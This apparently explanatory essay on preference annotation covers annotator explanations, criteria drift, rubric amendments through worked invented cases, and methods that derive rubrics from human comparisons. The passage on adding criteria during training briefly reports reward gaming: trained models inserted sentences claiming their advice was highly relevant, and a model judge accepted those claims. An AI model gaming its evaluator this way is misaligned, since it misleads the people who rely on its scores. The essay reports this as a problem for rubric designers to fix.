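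Most choices between whole answers involve both kinds of question. In the landlord example, an annotator can quote the claim about rent but may struggle to explain why one letter sounds more likely to persuade the landlord. A reasonable compromise is to record the choice first and then ask which difference decided it. Annotators can quote the relevant text if there is any, or answer "hard to put into words". The developer should keep the first choice even if the annotator revises it while writing, since the revision may be either a corrected mistake or the effect that Wilson and Schooler found.

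Even if annotators record their choice first, knowing they will have to explain it may lead them to prefer the answer that is easier to defend. A developer can measure this effect by asking for notes on only a random half of the pairs and comparing the choices between the two halves. HelpSteer3 annotators scored five qualities and explained both helpfulness scores before ranking the answers, which is much more analysis before choosing than annotators need to do when they record the choice first.

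### Time, pay and notes written by models

Writing explanations takes longer than copying a sentence. At 40 words a minute, the 110 to 550 words that HelpSteer3 annotators wrote for each pair would take about three to 14 minutes to type, not counting time spent reading or checking facts. The short preference justification accounts for only 15 to 75 seconds of that. To find rubric gaps, a developer could collect short notes on every pair and ask for longer ones only when annotators disagree.

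In *Overview of the Preference Prediction Task at the ELOQUENT 2025 lab*, Mikhailov, Artemova and colleagues (2025) had fifteen native English speakers compare answers on five criteria and write a detailed explanation for each judgement. The annotators earned about $15 an hour on average, and a team leader checked their work and exchanged feedback with them. This kind of supervision can catch empty or repetitive reasons, but it becomes harder with a large group, such as the more than 6,400 annotators who worked on HelpSteer3-Preference.

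Pay can also affect flagging. A HelpSteer3 annotator who flagged a task didn't have to write the explanations. If the developer paid the same for flagged and completed tasks, annotators could save time by flagging too many. If it paid nothing for flagged tasks, annotators who had already spent several minutes reading would have a reason not to report a fault. Paying for time avoids both incentives, and asking for a choice even on flagged pairs, as in Ekphrasis, makes flagging less attractive as a shortcut.

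Annotators can also have a language model write their notes. *Prevalence and Prevention of Large Language Model Use in Crowd Work* (Veselovsky, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2023) estimated that around 30% of workers used one for a summarising task with no rule against it. Asking workers not to use one and making it harder to do so, for example by disabling copy and paste, cut the figure by about half. HelpSteer3-Preference banned AI-generated text, but a ban alone probably doesn't stop everyone. Disabling paste would also make quoting harder, so a developer who wants quotations could let annotators highlight a passage instead.

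A model's fluent explanation may not match the annotator's reason, even when both prefer the same answer. Mikhailov and colleagues challenged research teams to build systems that predicted human judgements and explained them. The best system predicted 57% of judgements correctly, but its explanations agreed with the human ones only 33% of the time, as judged by GPT-4o. So for at least 24% of judgements, the system predicted the annotator's choice but not the reason for it.

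That system used a model with only one billion parameters, and much stronger models would probably do better. Two different explanations can also both be reasonable. But a developer who mistakes a model's note for an annotator's may write a rule for a problem the annotator never had.

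## How people revise a rubric after hard cases

Annotators' notes can show a developer where the rubric ran out, but someone still has to decide what it should require. The work runs in a loop:

1. Collect the pairs that annotators flagged or split on, with their notes.
2. Group the pairs by the decision that the rubric leaves out.
3. Decide which answer should win in each pair.
4. Write a rule that gives those results, or record a decided pair as a precedent.
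5. Test the change on pairs that nobody used to write it.
6. Relabel the old pairs that the change affects.
7. Record the new version and the reasons for it.

Annotators then use the new version and report new hard cases. People discover part of what they want only by judging answers, so they can't fully finish the rubric before labelling starts.

### Criteria drift

In *Who Validates the Validators?*, Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues (2024) watched nine people who build products with language models try to define good output. A model had picked out up to three well-known people or things from each of 100 tweets and described each one in a sentence. Participants had up to 40 minutes to choose criteria and mark outputs as good or bad while thinking aloud.

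Participants in a study by Shankar and colleagues needed criteria to grade the outputs, but could only work out their criteria by grading. The researchers call the resulting change criteria drift. Participants added criteria when they met a new type of bad output, and they also reinterpreted existing ones. For example, two participants required the extracted names to be proper nouns, and at first they failed any output with even one exception. After seeing more outputs, both wanted to require only that most of the names were proper nouns.

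Reinterpretation is harder for a developer to notice, because the wording of the rubric can stay the same while the labels change meaning. For example, every participant in the study had a criterion against hashtags, but one took it to mean that the model should ignore "#Nike" altogether, while another wanted the model to extract "Nike" without the symbol.

The study was small, and its participants graded single outputs instead of comparing pairs. It also doesn't show that the later criteria were better. Szymanski, Gebreegziabher and colleagues (2026), in *Designing Staged Evaluation Workflows for LLMs*, suggest that some drift may be overfitting, where the criteria fit the examples at hand too closely to work on new ones.

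In one study, five dietitians, five maths teachers, ten people who had used services like theirs and five language models each wrote criteria for three requests, such as one for weight-loss advice, before seeing any answers. They then read three AI answers to each request and revised or added to their criteria.

After reading the answers, all the groups began to write criteria about features the answers already had. When one answer opened by calling a product a poor choice, a dietitian added a criterion that answers should say right away whether a product is ideal. The dietitians wrote an average of 2.6 criteria about asking follow-up questions before seeing any answers, but added or revised an average of only 0.6 afterwards. They may still have wanted those questions, but the answers seem to have drawn their attention elsewhere.

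Other new criteria look less like overfitting. One dietitian added a criterion ruling out the paleo diet after an answer recommended it, which is a professional objection to a mistake. The study had no group that revised its criteria without seeing answers, so some of the changes may have come from having more time to think. Szymanski and colleagues recommend that experts write criteria before they see any output, and review outputs later if there is money for it. This at least keeps a record of what the experts wanted before the answers influenced them.

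Ashktorab, Johnson and colleagues (2025) recommend showing people varied tasks so that their criteria don't become too specific. In *EvalAssist*, they had 15 practitioners refine criteria for a model judge. When the judge's verdict differed from theirs, some practitioners made a criterion more specific, some made it more general, and some changed their own verdict.

Criteria seemed more stable in a study of a scoring tool called Attune. In *Who's Keeping Score?*, Chopra, Shankar and colleagues (2026) gave eight domain experts a list of criteria that a model had drawn from comparisons of the material. Five experts added one or two criteria, five deleted between one and three, and they rarely returned to the list after first checking it. Experts may have fewer criteria left to discover when the list comes from real examples. But each expert worked for only 35 to 40 minutes, and several wanted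 to change a criterion's definition. The tool didn't let them do this directly, so some deleted criteria and added them again with new definitions. Their criteria were therefore changing more than the small number of additions suggests.

### A clarifying question or a guess

In an invented case, a user asks a chatbot, "Can I put my tomato plants outside yet?" Answer A asks where the user lives. Answer B says yes, because the danger of frost has passed. The rubric tells annotators to choose the more helpful and accurate answer, and to prefer answers that give urgent help without delay. Two of three annotators choose B, and they leave these notes:

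- "B answers the question. A makes the user ask twice."
- "B is more helpful, though it could be wrong in colder places."
- "A is more helpful, because nobody can answer this without knowing the place."

Two of the annotators cite helpfulness as their reason for preferring opposite answers, so the rubric is ambiguous about whether a question can count as help. The third sees a conflict between helpfulness and accuracy.

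Suppose annotators flag or disagree on 60 of the month's 400 pairs. The developer groups these pairs by the decision the rubric doesn't settle, not by subject. The tomato pair belongs with one about a tax deadline and one about translating a letter, because in each the annotator must choose between an answer that asks a clarifying question and one that guesses. A second tomato pair, on which annotators disagreed about length, belongs in another group. After setting aside likely mistakes and differences in taste, the developer has 18 pairs about clarifying questions.

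The person responsible for the rubric decides these pairs one at a time before trying to word a rule, because people may agree about a particular case even when they can't agree on a broader principle. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) describes case-based methods that draw on this idea.

The owner prefers the question in the tomato case because a frost could kill the plants and the user can reply in one word. When someone asks how long to boil an egg, the owner prefers an answer that gives times for both soft and hard eggs over one that asks which the user likes. When someone wants a film for the evening, the owner prefers three suggestions over a question about favourite genres, because a poor suggestion does almost no harm.

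From these decisions the owner writes a rule:

> Prefer a clarifying question if the missing fact would change the answer and acting on a wrong guess would cause the user more trouble than answering the question. Otherwise, prefer the answer that goes ahead and states any assumption it makes.

### A definition, a priority or a decided example

This rule sharpens the definition of "helpful". The owner could instead have ranked the criteria or simply published the tomato pair with its verdict.

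| Amendment | Wording for the tomato pair | When it suits |
|---|---|---|
| Sharper definition | A question counts as helpful if the missing fact matters and a wrong guess would be costly | Annotators cite one criterion for opposite answers |
| Priority between criteria | If the more helpful answer may be inaccurate, accuracy comes first | Annotators agree on what each criterion favours but weigh the criteria differently |
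| Decided example | A beats B, because frost dates depend on the place and frost can kill the plants | Annotators can recognise the difference more easily than they can define it |

*Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence* (He, Nadeem and colleagues, 2025) points out that American law uses all three methods: legislatures and agencies clarify vague statutes, federal law takes priority over conflicting state law, and courts follow earlier rulings.

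Adding a definition to a rubric introduces new words to argue about, such as "costly". A priority rule applies to far more pairs than the ones that prompted it, so "accuracy comes first" would also apply to a long, useful answer with one wrong date. A decided example affects fewer pairs, but annotators have to judge whether a new pair is similar enough for the example to apply.

In *Case Repositories*, Feng, Chen and colleagues (2023) propose a way to make that judgement easier. They began with 33 legal questions that people might ask a chatbot, many of them from a Reddit forum. In six workshops, 20 legal experts named the facts that would change which kind of answer was appropriate. For a company that sells data about players of its mobile game, those facts included where it operates and whether children play. A language model then varied such facts to create new cases. In the final step,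 members of the public rate five kinds of response to each case, including a refusal, a specific answer and a follow-up question.

The owner of the tomato rule could do the same on a small scale. If the user says they live in Madrid and it is June, a question about location is useless and B should win. If they are asking about one cheap plant, the verdict may be less clear. Annotators can use these variations to see which facts the original decision depended on.

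Feng and colleagues also warn that some cases make weak precedents, because people care little about the outcome or the case lacks key details. The tomato pair is an exception to the second reason, because the missing location is what annotators have to judge. The owner should note this beside the verdict.

In *Case Law Grounding*, Chen and Zhang (2023) compared making decisions from past cases with making them from written guidelines. Members of three Reddit communities decided whether to keep or remove comments, and people from two demographic groups rated how toxic posts were. In the past-case method, a program found similar cases, and participants marked each one as a precedent or as inapplicable because of a critical difference. The verdicts on the chosen precedents then determined the new decision.

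In four of the five groups, participants who had to follow precedents were significantly more accurate than those using guidelines, with gains of 16.0 to 23.3 percentage points. Participants who saw the same precedents but could decide for themselves did not do significantly better than those using guidelines. A rubric owner who adds examples should therefore tell annotators whether they must follow them.

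Accuracy in this test meant matching each group's established judgements, which favours a method that copies past judgements. Such a method would spread a bad precedent as efficiently as a good one. The tasks also involved single comments and posts, not pairs of answers.

A rule and a few examples can support each other. For clarifying questions, the owner could publish the rule with both the tomato pair, where asking is better, and the egg pair, where it is worse. An annotator who saw only the tomato pair might conclude that asking is always better.

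A developer can also leave a rule as it is and tell annotators how to read it, for instance by its literal words or by its purpose. A study by He and colleagues tested this with five language models on five rules on which the models had disagreed. The models usually disagreed less when they were all given the same instruction than when they were given none, although which instructions helped varied by rule.

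### Testing the change on new pairs

The 18 pairs can't test the rule, because the owner wrote it to fit them. A fair test needs new pairs, which the owner decides in advance and keeps hidden from the annotators. Suppose there are 40, and two annotators judge each pair under the old rubric, two others under the new rule, and two more under a blunt alternative that says always to prefer the question. The invented results are:

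| Rubric | Both annotators agree | Both choose the owner's answer |
|---|---|---|
| Old rubric | 24 of 40 | 15 of 40 |
| New rule | 34 of 40 | 31 of 40 |
| "Always prefer the question" | 39 of 40 | 22 of 40 |

Agreement rises from 60% to 85% under the new rule. If the two results are independent, the standard error of the difference is about 9.6 percentage points, so the rise is about 2.6 standard errors and probably isn't due to chance.

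The blunt rule produces the most agreement because annotators only have to look for a question mark, so a developer who measured agreement alone would have chosen it. But it gives the wrong result for the requests about eggs and films, and for many others.

The owner should also include ordinary pairs in which neither answer asks a question, to check that the change does not affect them. People often misjudge how widely a change will apply. In an early study for Attune, one participant wanted a local correction but the model rescored everything, while another expected a broad effect but changed very few scores.

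New pairs can also reveal a conflict that the amendment creates. Suppose a user writes that their dog has just eaten chocolate. One answer asks how much the dog weighs and what kind of chocolate it was. The other tells the user to phone a vet immediately and have those details ready. Under the old rubric this pair was easy, because the criterion about urgent help favours the second answer. That criterion still applies, but the new rule favours the first answer, because the missing facts would change the advice and a wrong guess could do serious harm.

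The rubric's owner can add a priority rule that, in an emergency, an answer should give the immediate steps before asking any questions. This rule needs its own test, because annotators may disagree about what counts as an emergency.

Before testing a rubric with annotators, its owner can have a model check the wording. *iRULER* (Bai, Muller and colleagues, 2026) describes a writing tool that scores a user's rubric against a rubric for rubrics and suggests improvements. In an experiment with 36 people, a model judge rated the rubrics produced with the tool above those produced with simpler forms of feedback. Six other people used the tool to revise a rubric while applying it to their own writing. This kind of check can catch overlapping levels or a vague criterion, but it may not catch a clearly written rule that rewards the wrong answer.

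### When disagreement falls for the wrong reason

He et al. measured how rewriting a rule affects disagreement. They turned principles that Anthropic had published for its Claude models into rules and chose the five that caused the most disagreement. They then prompted a single language model to read each rule in 12 ways adapted from legal interpretation and judge whether answers in real chatbot conversations complied with it.

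They measured disagreement by entropy:

D = −Σ p(y) log p(y)

p(y) is the share of the 12 readings that give verdict y. With two possible verdicts and base-2 logarithms, D is 0 when all the readings agree and 1 when they split evenly. If one of the 12 differs from the rest, D is about 0.41.

A second model proposed new wordings after seeing conversations where the readings had differed. The researchers used other conversations to choose among the proposals, then measured the results on 5,000 more that they had not used in the rewriting.

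| Original rule | Revised rule | Disagreement before | Disagreement after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discourage and oppose torture, slavery and cruelty | Do not promote or condone them | 0.265 | 0.027 |
| Respect everyone's privacy, property and other rights | Do not infringe upon them | 0.345 | 0.096 |
| Respect freedom of thought, expression and religion | Do not include content that violates it | 0.317 | 0.051 |
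| Minimise overall threats to humanity | Prioritise actions that reduce global risks and harm | 0.413 | 0.033 |
| Minimise long-term risks for humanity | Prioritise actions that reduce long-term risks | 0.337 | 0.016 |

Disagreement fell by 72% to 95%, and the reductions held up on new conversations. But all 12 readings came from one model, so the experiment doesn't show that people would agree more.

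The first three revisions also each replace a duty to do something with a ban on doing the opposite. A cake recipe doesn't oppose torture, so it would fail the original rule taken literally, though it would probably pass if the rule were read according to its purpose. It passes the revised rule on either reading. Much of the improvement may therefore come from conversations to which the rule was never relevant. In a conversation about torture, however, a neutral answer would pass the revised rule but fail the original.

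For each of the five chosen revisions, most of the seven people who checked it saw no substantial change in meaning. He and colleagues acknowledge that meaning can change, and that greater consistency doesn't guarantee that a rule matches what its writer intended. One of their methods penalised large edits, which helps keep a revision close to the original, but a very small edit, such as adding the word "not", can reverse a rule's meaning. A rubric's owner can guard against changes in meaning by comparing annotators' choices with verdicts made before the rewriting, as in the test with 40 pairs.

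### Old labels and longer rubrics

Every amendment leaves a dataset labelled under different rules. Suppose annotators chose the question in 40% of 1,500 old labels on pairs like the tomato one, then chose it in 90% of 500 new labels under the amended rule. If a reward model is trained on both sets without distinguishing them, the question is preferred in 52.5% of its training labels. That corresponds to a Bradley-Terry gap of 0.10, compared with 2.20 for the new labels alone, so most of the amendment's effect would be lost in training.

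The developer can find those 1,500 pairs by searching for ones in which only one answer asks the user a question. Relabelling them at two minutes each would take 50 hours. If that is too much work, leaving the pairs out of training is probably better than mixing labels made under the two rules.

Annotators can also carry an old rule into new labels. One participant in Shankar and colleagues' study gave a bad grade to an output they did not believe was bad, to stay consistent with their earlier grades. Others went back and changed their earlier grades. Annotators should therefore know that following a new version of the rubric matters more than matching their past choices.

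This is only possible if the developer stores the rubric's version number with every label. The record of each version should include the old and new wording, the pairs that prompted the change, and the owner's verdicts and reasons. He and colleagues note that legislatures leave records that can help courts interpret a statute, while people who write principles for AI models usually leave nothing comparable. Without such a record, a later owner might delete the emergency exception because it looks redundant.

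A rubric that grows with every hard case eventually becomes too long to apply. Three of the nine participants in Shankar and colleagues' study found it difficult to hold all their criteria in mind while grading, even on a simple task. Annotators who can't remember a rule will apply it inconsistently, and that inconsistency may look like a new gap in the rubric.

Rubric owners need to remove rules as well as add them. Attune's users deleted criteria that overlapped or were too specific, including one that applied to a single lease in the set. A labelling tool could also show the rule about clarifying questions only when one of the answers contains a question. If a rule settles just two or three pairs a year, recording those pairs as decided examples may be enough.

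### Who decides

Annotators are well placed to report a gap, but they shouldn't have to settle it on their own. They would settle it in different ways, and people working under time pressure have a reason to favour rules that are quick to apply. One named owner should make the final decision after hearing from people who know the subject and people who will use the answers.

Experts and users notice different things. In Szymanski and colleagues' study, the dietitians and teachers concentrated on whether advice was correct and would serve people well over time, while the other participants cared more about whether they could follow it. The language models mostly restated the request, and one model's criteria called for an explanation involving the glycaemic index where a dietitian wanted answers to avoid the term. A vet should therefore check the emergency exception for the dog. How often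 a chatbot should interrupt people with questions is a product decision for the developer, not for a vet or a gardener.

The owner can also decide to leave a criterion open. Some of Szymanski and colleagues' participants deliberately kept criteria broad to mark points that people still needed to discuss. If users differ over how many questions they will tolerate, the developer can record the range of views instead of enforcing one. The owner should then note in the rubric that the criterion is open on purpose, or annotators may treat the omission as an oversight and keep flagging it.

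### When to stop

He et al. stopped one of their rewriting methods when a round reduced average disagreement by less than 0.01. People judging 40 pairs can't detect changes that small, since each pair is worth 2.5 percentage points. A more practical test uses fresh random batches of, say, 200 pairs. The owner can stop revising when two batches in a row contain no missing decision that comes up more than once, and the latest amendment no longer brings annotators measurably closer to the owner's hidden verdicts. Pairs on which people differ only in taste don't count as missing decisions.

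If a check of 400 random pairs finds none that the rubric fails to settle, the true rate of such pairs is probably below about 0.75% (three divided by 400). In a dataset of 50,000 pairs, that could still mean up to 375 unsettled pairs. Whether to look for them depends on how serious a wrong choice would be.

Shankar and colleagues doubt that criteria ever settle completely, because people adapt them to the outputs they see. They compare this to a court, where new cases keep arriving, and warn that changing the model can make the criteria drift again. A newer chatbot might reply to the gardener, "Not if the nights still fall below 10°C. Where do you live?" That answer both gives useful advice and asks a question, so the rule for choosing between the two no longer fits, and the owner has a new hard case.

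## Rubrics that models derive from comparisons and comments

The owner of the tomato rule could read 60 hard cases and write the rule by hand. Most preference datasets are far too large for that, and many contain only choices, without comments. Researchers now have language models read the choices or comments and write the criteria. They usually test whether the criteria predict choices the model hasn't seen. A criterion can pass that test even if nobody made a choice because of it.

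### Principles from labels alone

In a method called Constitutional AI, a developer writes a short list of principles and a model judges answers by them. Findeis, Hüllermeier and colleagues (2024), in *Inverse Constitutional AI*, worked in the opposite direction. They started with people's choices and searched for the short list that would best reproduce them, in five steps:

1. A language model reads one pair of answers and its label, and proposes principles that would explain the choice, such as preferring the more polite answer. It repeats this for every pair.
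2. A program groups principles that mean nearly the same thing.
3. The program keeps one principle from each group, picked at random.
4. A model applies each remaining principle to every pair and votes for the first answer, the second or "not relevant".
5. The program drops principles that don't help to reproduce the labels or that apply to fewer than 10% of pairs. It ranks the others by correct votes minus incorrect votes and keeps the top few.

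The last two steps matter most. When the researchers left them out, performance dropped on every dataset, presumably because a model can generate a plausible reason for almost any single choice.

Findeis and colleagues derived principles from 65 human-labelled pairs in the AlpacaEval data and tested them on 65 others. GPT-4o matched people's choices about as often with the principles as without them. This is little evidence about the principles' value, because GPT-4o's preferences were already close to those of most annotators. So the researchers reversed every label and derived new principles. GPT-4o matched 27% of the reversed labels without principles and 66% with the new ones. The method can therefore recover preferences that differ from the model's own, though far from perfectly.

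Ranking principles by correct minus incorrect votes favours weak ones that apply to almost every pair. On data from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare two chatbots' answers, a principle that favours overly long answers applied to 97.1% of pairs and was right on 57.1% of those. A principle that favours numbered lists was right more often, 62.3% of the time, but applied to only 45.5% of pairs. Correct minus incorrect votes come to 13.8% of all pairs for length and 11.2% for lists, so length ranks higher. A developer who copied the top of such a ranking into a rubric would be telling annotators to reward overly long answers. This preference isn't limited to one website. *Feedback Forensics* (2025) measured a preference for more verbose answers in all three datasets it compared, with the strongest in MultiPref.

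Findeis and colleagues point out that several lists of principles may fit the same labels equally well, and that their method can't show which principles, if any, the annotators used.

### Preferences that nobody had listed

In *What's In My Human Feedback?*, Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026) start with the differences between the two answers and use the labels only at the end. A program converts each answer into a long list of numbers that represents its meaning, then subtracts one list from the other. A sparse autoencoder, a small neural network, learns to rebuild each difference from about four of its 32 features.

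A language model then reads five pairs in which a feature is strong and describes the feature in words. Another model applies that description to 300 pairs that played no part in writing it, and the researchers discard descriptions that don't track the feature. Only then do they bring in the labels:

P(A preferred) = σ(α + βz + γℓ)

Here z is how much more answer A shows the feature than answer B, ℓ is the difference in word count, and α allows for any general preference for one position. β is the effect of the feature at constant length, and σ turns the total into a probability, as in the Bradley-Terry formula.

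The researchers applied this to seven datasets, after removing questions with objectively correct answers. The table shows some of the preferences they found, each as a change in an answer's chance of winning.

| Dataset | Feature of the answer | Change in win rate |
|---|---|---|
| LMArena (formerly Chatbot Arena) | Refuses the request | −31 points |
| LMArena | Uses headings, lists and bold text | +19 points |
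| HH-RLHF | Gives direct advice instead of asking a clarifying question | +7 points |
| HH-RLHF | Expresses uncertainty or deflects | −14 points |
| PRISM, conversations on values and controversial topics | Declines to give personal opinions | −14 points |
| Community Alignment, also about values | Emphasises sustainability | −34 points |

Several of these would make bad rules. Many of the refusals that LMArena's users voted down were correct refusals of harmful requests. When Movva and colleagues read the pairs behind the last row, they found that sustainability mostly had nothing to do with what the user had asked. Hostility to environmentalism is an unlikely explanation, since about 75% of Community Alignment's annotators described themselves as centrist or left-leaning. A rule against mentioning sustainability would predict those choices well, but it would penalise a good answer to someone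 who wants to cut their household's emissions.

The clarifying-question row applies to the tomato pair. A rubric derived from HH-RLHF would tend to favour the answer that guesses, even when a wrong guess would kill the plants.

Labels can't reveal a preference about something that never differs between the two answers. If neither answer in any pair asks a question, for example, the labels can't show whether annotators want questions. PRISM's answers came from 21 models and differed mostly in tone, style and willingness to engage. Community Alignment had one model write four answers with diverse values, which differed more in content. A developer can check what differs between the answers before paying for any labels, because the first two stages of the method don't use them.

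The features also miss some of what can be predicted about the labels. They scored 0.672 on average, on a scale where guessing scores 0.5 and perfect prediction scores 1, while a reward model trained on the same labels scored 0.766.

### Recovering the weights of known criteria

A developer may already have the criteria and lack only their weights. *When Rubrics Do Not Decide* (2026) describes how a few choices can narrow the weights. Suppose an annotator rates answer A two points higher than answer B for accuracy and one point lower for helpfulness, and chooses A. If the annotator is adding up weighted scores, and the two weights sum to 1, accuracy must carry more than a third of the weight. If the annotator then rejects an answer in a second pair that is one point more accurate and two points less helpful than the other, accuracy must carry less than two thirds.

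A third choice might require accuracy to carry more than three quarters of the weight. No pair of weights would fit all three choices, so the annotator can't be adding up these two criteria with fixed weights. An average weight would hide this from the developer. The researchers tried this method on 80 of MultiPref's annotators, using between one and eight early choices from each, and concluded that the weights still need a separate check against the annotator's other choices.

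### A new rubric for each prompt

Principles that cover a whole dataset have to be general. In *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation*, Lv, Zhou and colleagues (2026) trained a model to write a separate rubric for each request. The requests were for long research reports that AI systems compile from many web pages. For each of 5,651 requests, the researchers kept the two best reports, and three experts from a pool of 16 chose between them. The majority's choice became the label.

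In training, the model reads a request and writes several candidate rubrics with weighted items. A second model scores both reports on every item from 1 to 10 and takes the weighted average for each report. The rubric gets +1 if the report the experts preferred scores higher and −1 if it doesn't. A model judge can also add points for the rubric's coherence and completeness, and the rubric loses a point if a program can't read its format.

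The researchers kept about a tenth of the requests for the test:

| Method | Experts' choices predicted |
|---|---|
| One general rubric written by people | 48.8% |
| GPT-5 compares the reports without a rubric | 59.9% |
| GPT-5 writes a rubric for each request | 60.8% |
| Trained to imitate GPT-5's rubrics | 59.6% |
| Rewarded for the model judge's opinion of the rubric | 61.5% |
| Rewarded for matching the experts' choices | 64.8% |
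| Rewarded for both | 65.7% |

With fewer than 600 test pairs, each figure could be off by about four points, so the last two rows are effectively tied. The experts' choices seem to account for most of the improvement. The general rubric did no better than chance, perhaps because both reports in a pair had already passed a check for obvious faults, and a general rubric detects little else.

The learned rubrics also worked as a training signal. A research system trained on them scored 49.3 on DeepResearch Bench, a test of research reports, while the same system trained on GPT-5's rubrics scored 43.4. Models judged the reports, so this doesn't show that the experts would have seen the same improvement.

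### Is human agreement a ceiling?

Two experts who judged the same pair of reports agreed 71.4% of the time (kappa 0.428). Lv and colleagues call this a practical upper bound for any model trained on these labels, and say that a model that agreed with the majority of three experts 65.68% of the time closes most of the gap. But a majority is steadier than one person, so a model could agree with it more than 71.4% of the time.

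How much more often depends on why the experts disagreed. They were unanimous on 57.8% of pairs. If they judged independently, at least two situations would produce that figure.

In the first case, the right choice is obvious to everyone on about 44% of pairs, and experts choose at random on the rest. Random choices are unanimous a quarter of the time, so experts agree unanimously on 57.8% of all pairs. The best possible model would get all the obvious pairs and half of the others right, or about 72% of the total.

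In the second, one report is better in every pair, and each expert has an 83% chance of choosing it. All three again agree on 57.8% of pairs, but the majority picks the better report 92% of the time, so a model that always picks the better report would match 92% of the labels.

Any mixture of the two falls in between, so the figure that Lv and colleagues treat as an upper bound is close to the lowest value the real bound could have. Measured from 50%, their model has covered about 70% of the distance to the bound in the first situation and 37% in the second. A developer could find out which situation is nearer the truth by having ten more experts judge a sample of the split pairs. Votes of five to five would point to random choices, while votes of eight to two would mean that a rubric could still capture something more.

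Both bounds limit only how well a rubric can match these experts. If the experts are all biased towards long reports, a rubric that ignores length would match them less often but might still be better.

### Learning from an expert's comments

Yoshida, Kuroki and colleagues (2026), in *Feedback-to-Rubrics*, derive rubrics from the comments that reviewers leave in the margins of documents. A model drafts a rubric from a set of comments. Each criterion specifies when it applies, what to point out, where it stops and a neighbouring criterion takes over, and an example. A loop then improves the draft:

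1. A model reads a document, a marked passage and the rubric, and predicts the reviewer's comment. It also lists the criteria it used.
2. A model judge compares the prediction with the real comment, scores the match from 0 to 10 and explains the score.
3. Another model repairs the rubric. It adds a criterion if the reviewer raised a concern the rubric lacks, narrows or splits one that is too broad, clarifies when one applies, and merges duplicates.

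Suppose a housing lawyer marks the sentence about withholding rent in the landlord letter and writes, "Only true in some places." A rubric that asks for evidence behind factual claims might lead the model to predict, "Add a source." That prediction is about the right passage and is close to the lawyer's concern, but a source wouldn't help a tenant who lives where the claim is false. A narrower criterion for legal claims that depend on location would fix this.

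The researchers ran ten rounds, picked the best rubric on a second set of documents and tested it on a third. Over nine tasks, the average match was 2.90 without a rubric, 4.66 with the first draft and 4.93 with the repaired one. The first draft accounts for 87% of the improvement. Giving the model the three most similar past comments instead of a rubric resulted in an average of 3.97.

Only two of the nine tasks used comments written by people. On research proposals, where a single reviewer wrote all the comments, the three scores were 3.00, 3.21 and 3.42, and repeated runs varied by more than those gains. On student essays, the scores were 7.98, 8.54 and 8.71. The large improvements came from tasks where a model had written the comments from an existing rubric, which makes a rubric easier to recover. Models also did all the scoring.

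Six of those artificial tasks had an original rubric available to check the learned rubrics against. On average, repair raised the learned rubrics' coverage of the original criteria by 1.17 points out of 10 and lowered their precision (freedom from unwanted criteria) by 0.19. In the cybersecurity task, precision fell by 1.06 while coverage barely changed. A developer who repairs a rubric this way will probably need to delete some of the criteria it adds.

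The test also gives the model the passage to comment on, so it shows whether the model can use a rubric to predict what a reviewer objects to in a marked sentence, but not whether the model would criticise sentences the reviewer left unmarked.

### Comparing answers one criterion at a time

Most derived rubrics score each answer separately and compare the totals. In *CriterAlign*, Li, Cvejić and colleagues (2026) found that this worked badly for predicting which of two programs people prefer. A model judge that compared the programs directly matched 60.4% of human verdicts (a win for either program or a tie), while the best earlier rubric method matched 55.0%.

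In their own method, a model writes criteria for the task, and a judge decides which program does better on each one. The verdict can be A, B, a tie or insufficient evidence. If a criterion produces a tie, a model tries to replace it with up to two narrower ones. The judge then repeats each comparison with the programs in the opposite order, and any criterion whose verdict changes is dropped. A final judge weighs the remaining verdicts rather than adding them up, since one serious bug can matter more than several small advantages in style.

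Comparing on each criterion raised accuracy from 55.0% to 61.8%. Splitting tied criteria added only 0.4 points, which could be chance in a test of 3,785 pairs. It also risks turning a tie into a preference based on a difference that perhaps nobody cares about. If both landlord letters are polite, for example, a model told to look for finer distinctions may separate them because only one thanks the landlord in advance.

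A larger gain came from written guidance on what the judge tends to miss. To produce it, a model compared the judge's reasons on a separate fifth of the data with reasons that a model had inferred from people's labels, then summarised the recurring differences. With this guidance and no criteria, the plain judge's score rose from 60.4% to 64.4%, about two thirds of the way to the full method's 66.3%. The guidance helps predict people's verdicts, but it is still a model's guess about why they reached them.

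### Adding criteria during training

A rubric written before training can't cover faults that appear only once a model is trained to score well on it. In one case, models learned to insert sentences saying that their advice was highly relevant, and the model judge accepted these claims. Viswanathan and colleagues had to add a requirement by hand when their model began writing overviews instead of answers. Rezaei, Vacareanu and colleagues (2025) automate the addition of such requirements in *Online Rubrics Elicitation from Pairwise Comparisons*.

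At each training step, the model being trained and an earlier version of it each answer the same prompt eight times. Another model compares the answers in pairs, lists differences that the rubric doesn't cover and turns them into weighted criteria. After removing duplicates, it adds about eight criteria to the human-written ones for that prompt. Suppose the rubric for a question about detecting carbon dioxide only rewards mentioning that limewater turns milky. The comparing model could add a criterion that rewards explaining that the reaction is specific to carbon dioxide, and another that penalises digressing into solubility. Training with the added criteria improved results by up to 8% over training with a fixed rubric.

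Rezaei and colleagues also give a mathematical reason for adding criteria:

error in the training update ≤ S × Σ|w_missing|

S reflects how sharply the model's output probabilities respond to training, and the sum is the total weight of the true criteria missing from the rubric. Adding a true criterion lowers the limit. The argument assumes that every criterion already in the rubric is true and has the right weight, so it does not apply if a false one is added. Although the method's name refers to pairwise comparisons, no person judges which answer is better. The same model identifies a difference between the answers and determines whether it deserves points.

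Tkachenko, Goh and colleagues (2026), in *Rubricon*, published in October, do without human preferences too. Their program has a model write five rubrics for a prompt and keeps the one whose criteria best separate a stronger model's answers from a weaker model's. For each criterion they calculate:

edge = share of strong answers that pass − share of weak answers that pass

The program then adds criteria by drawing on the four rejected drafts, checking the prompt for requirements the rubric lacks, writing deliberately bad answers to find faults the rubric doesn't cover, and writing an answer that meets every criterion to see what is still missing. Finally, it removes any criterion that has an edge below −0.10 or that an evasive answer could satisfy.

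The rankings these rubrics produced agreed with those from experts' rubrics 9% better than the best competing method's rankings did. The bad-answer step is also a good idea for rubrics written by people. A rubric's owner can ask a colleague to write the worst letter that would still get full marks.

A weakness of the edge is that it favours criteria that reward anything stronger models do more often, such as using section headings or writing at greater length. If all the strong answers use headings and a third of the weak ones do, a criterion that rewards headings has an edge of 0.67, and pruning by edge will keep it.

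### Predicting a choice and explaining it

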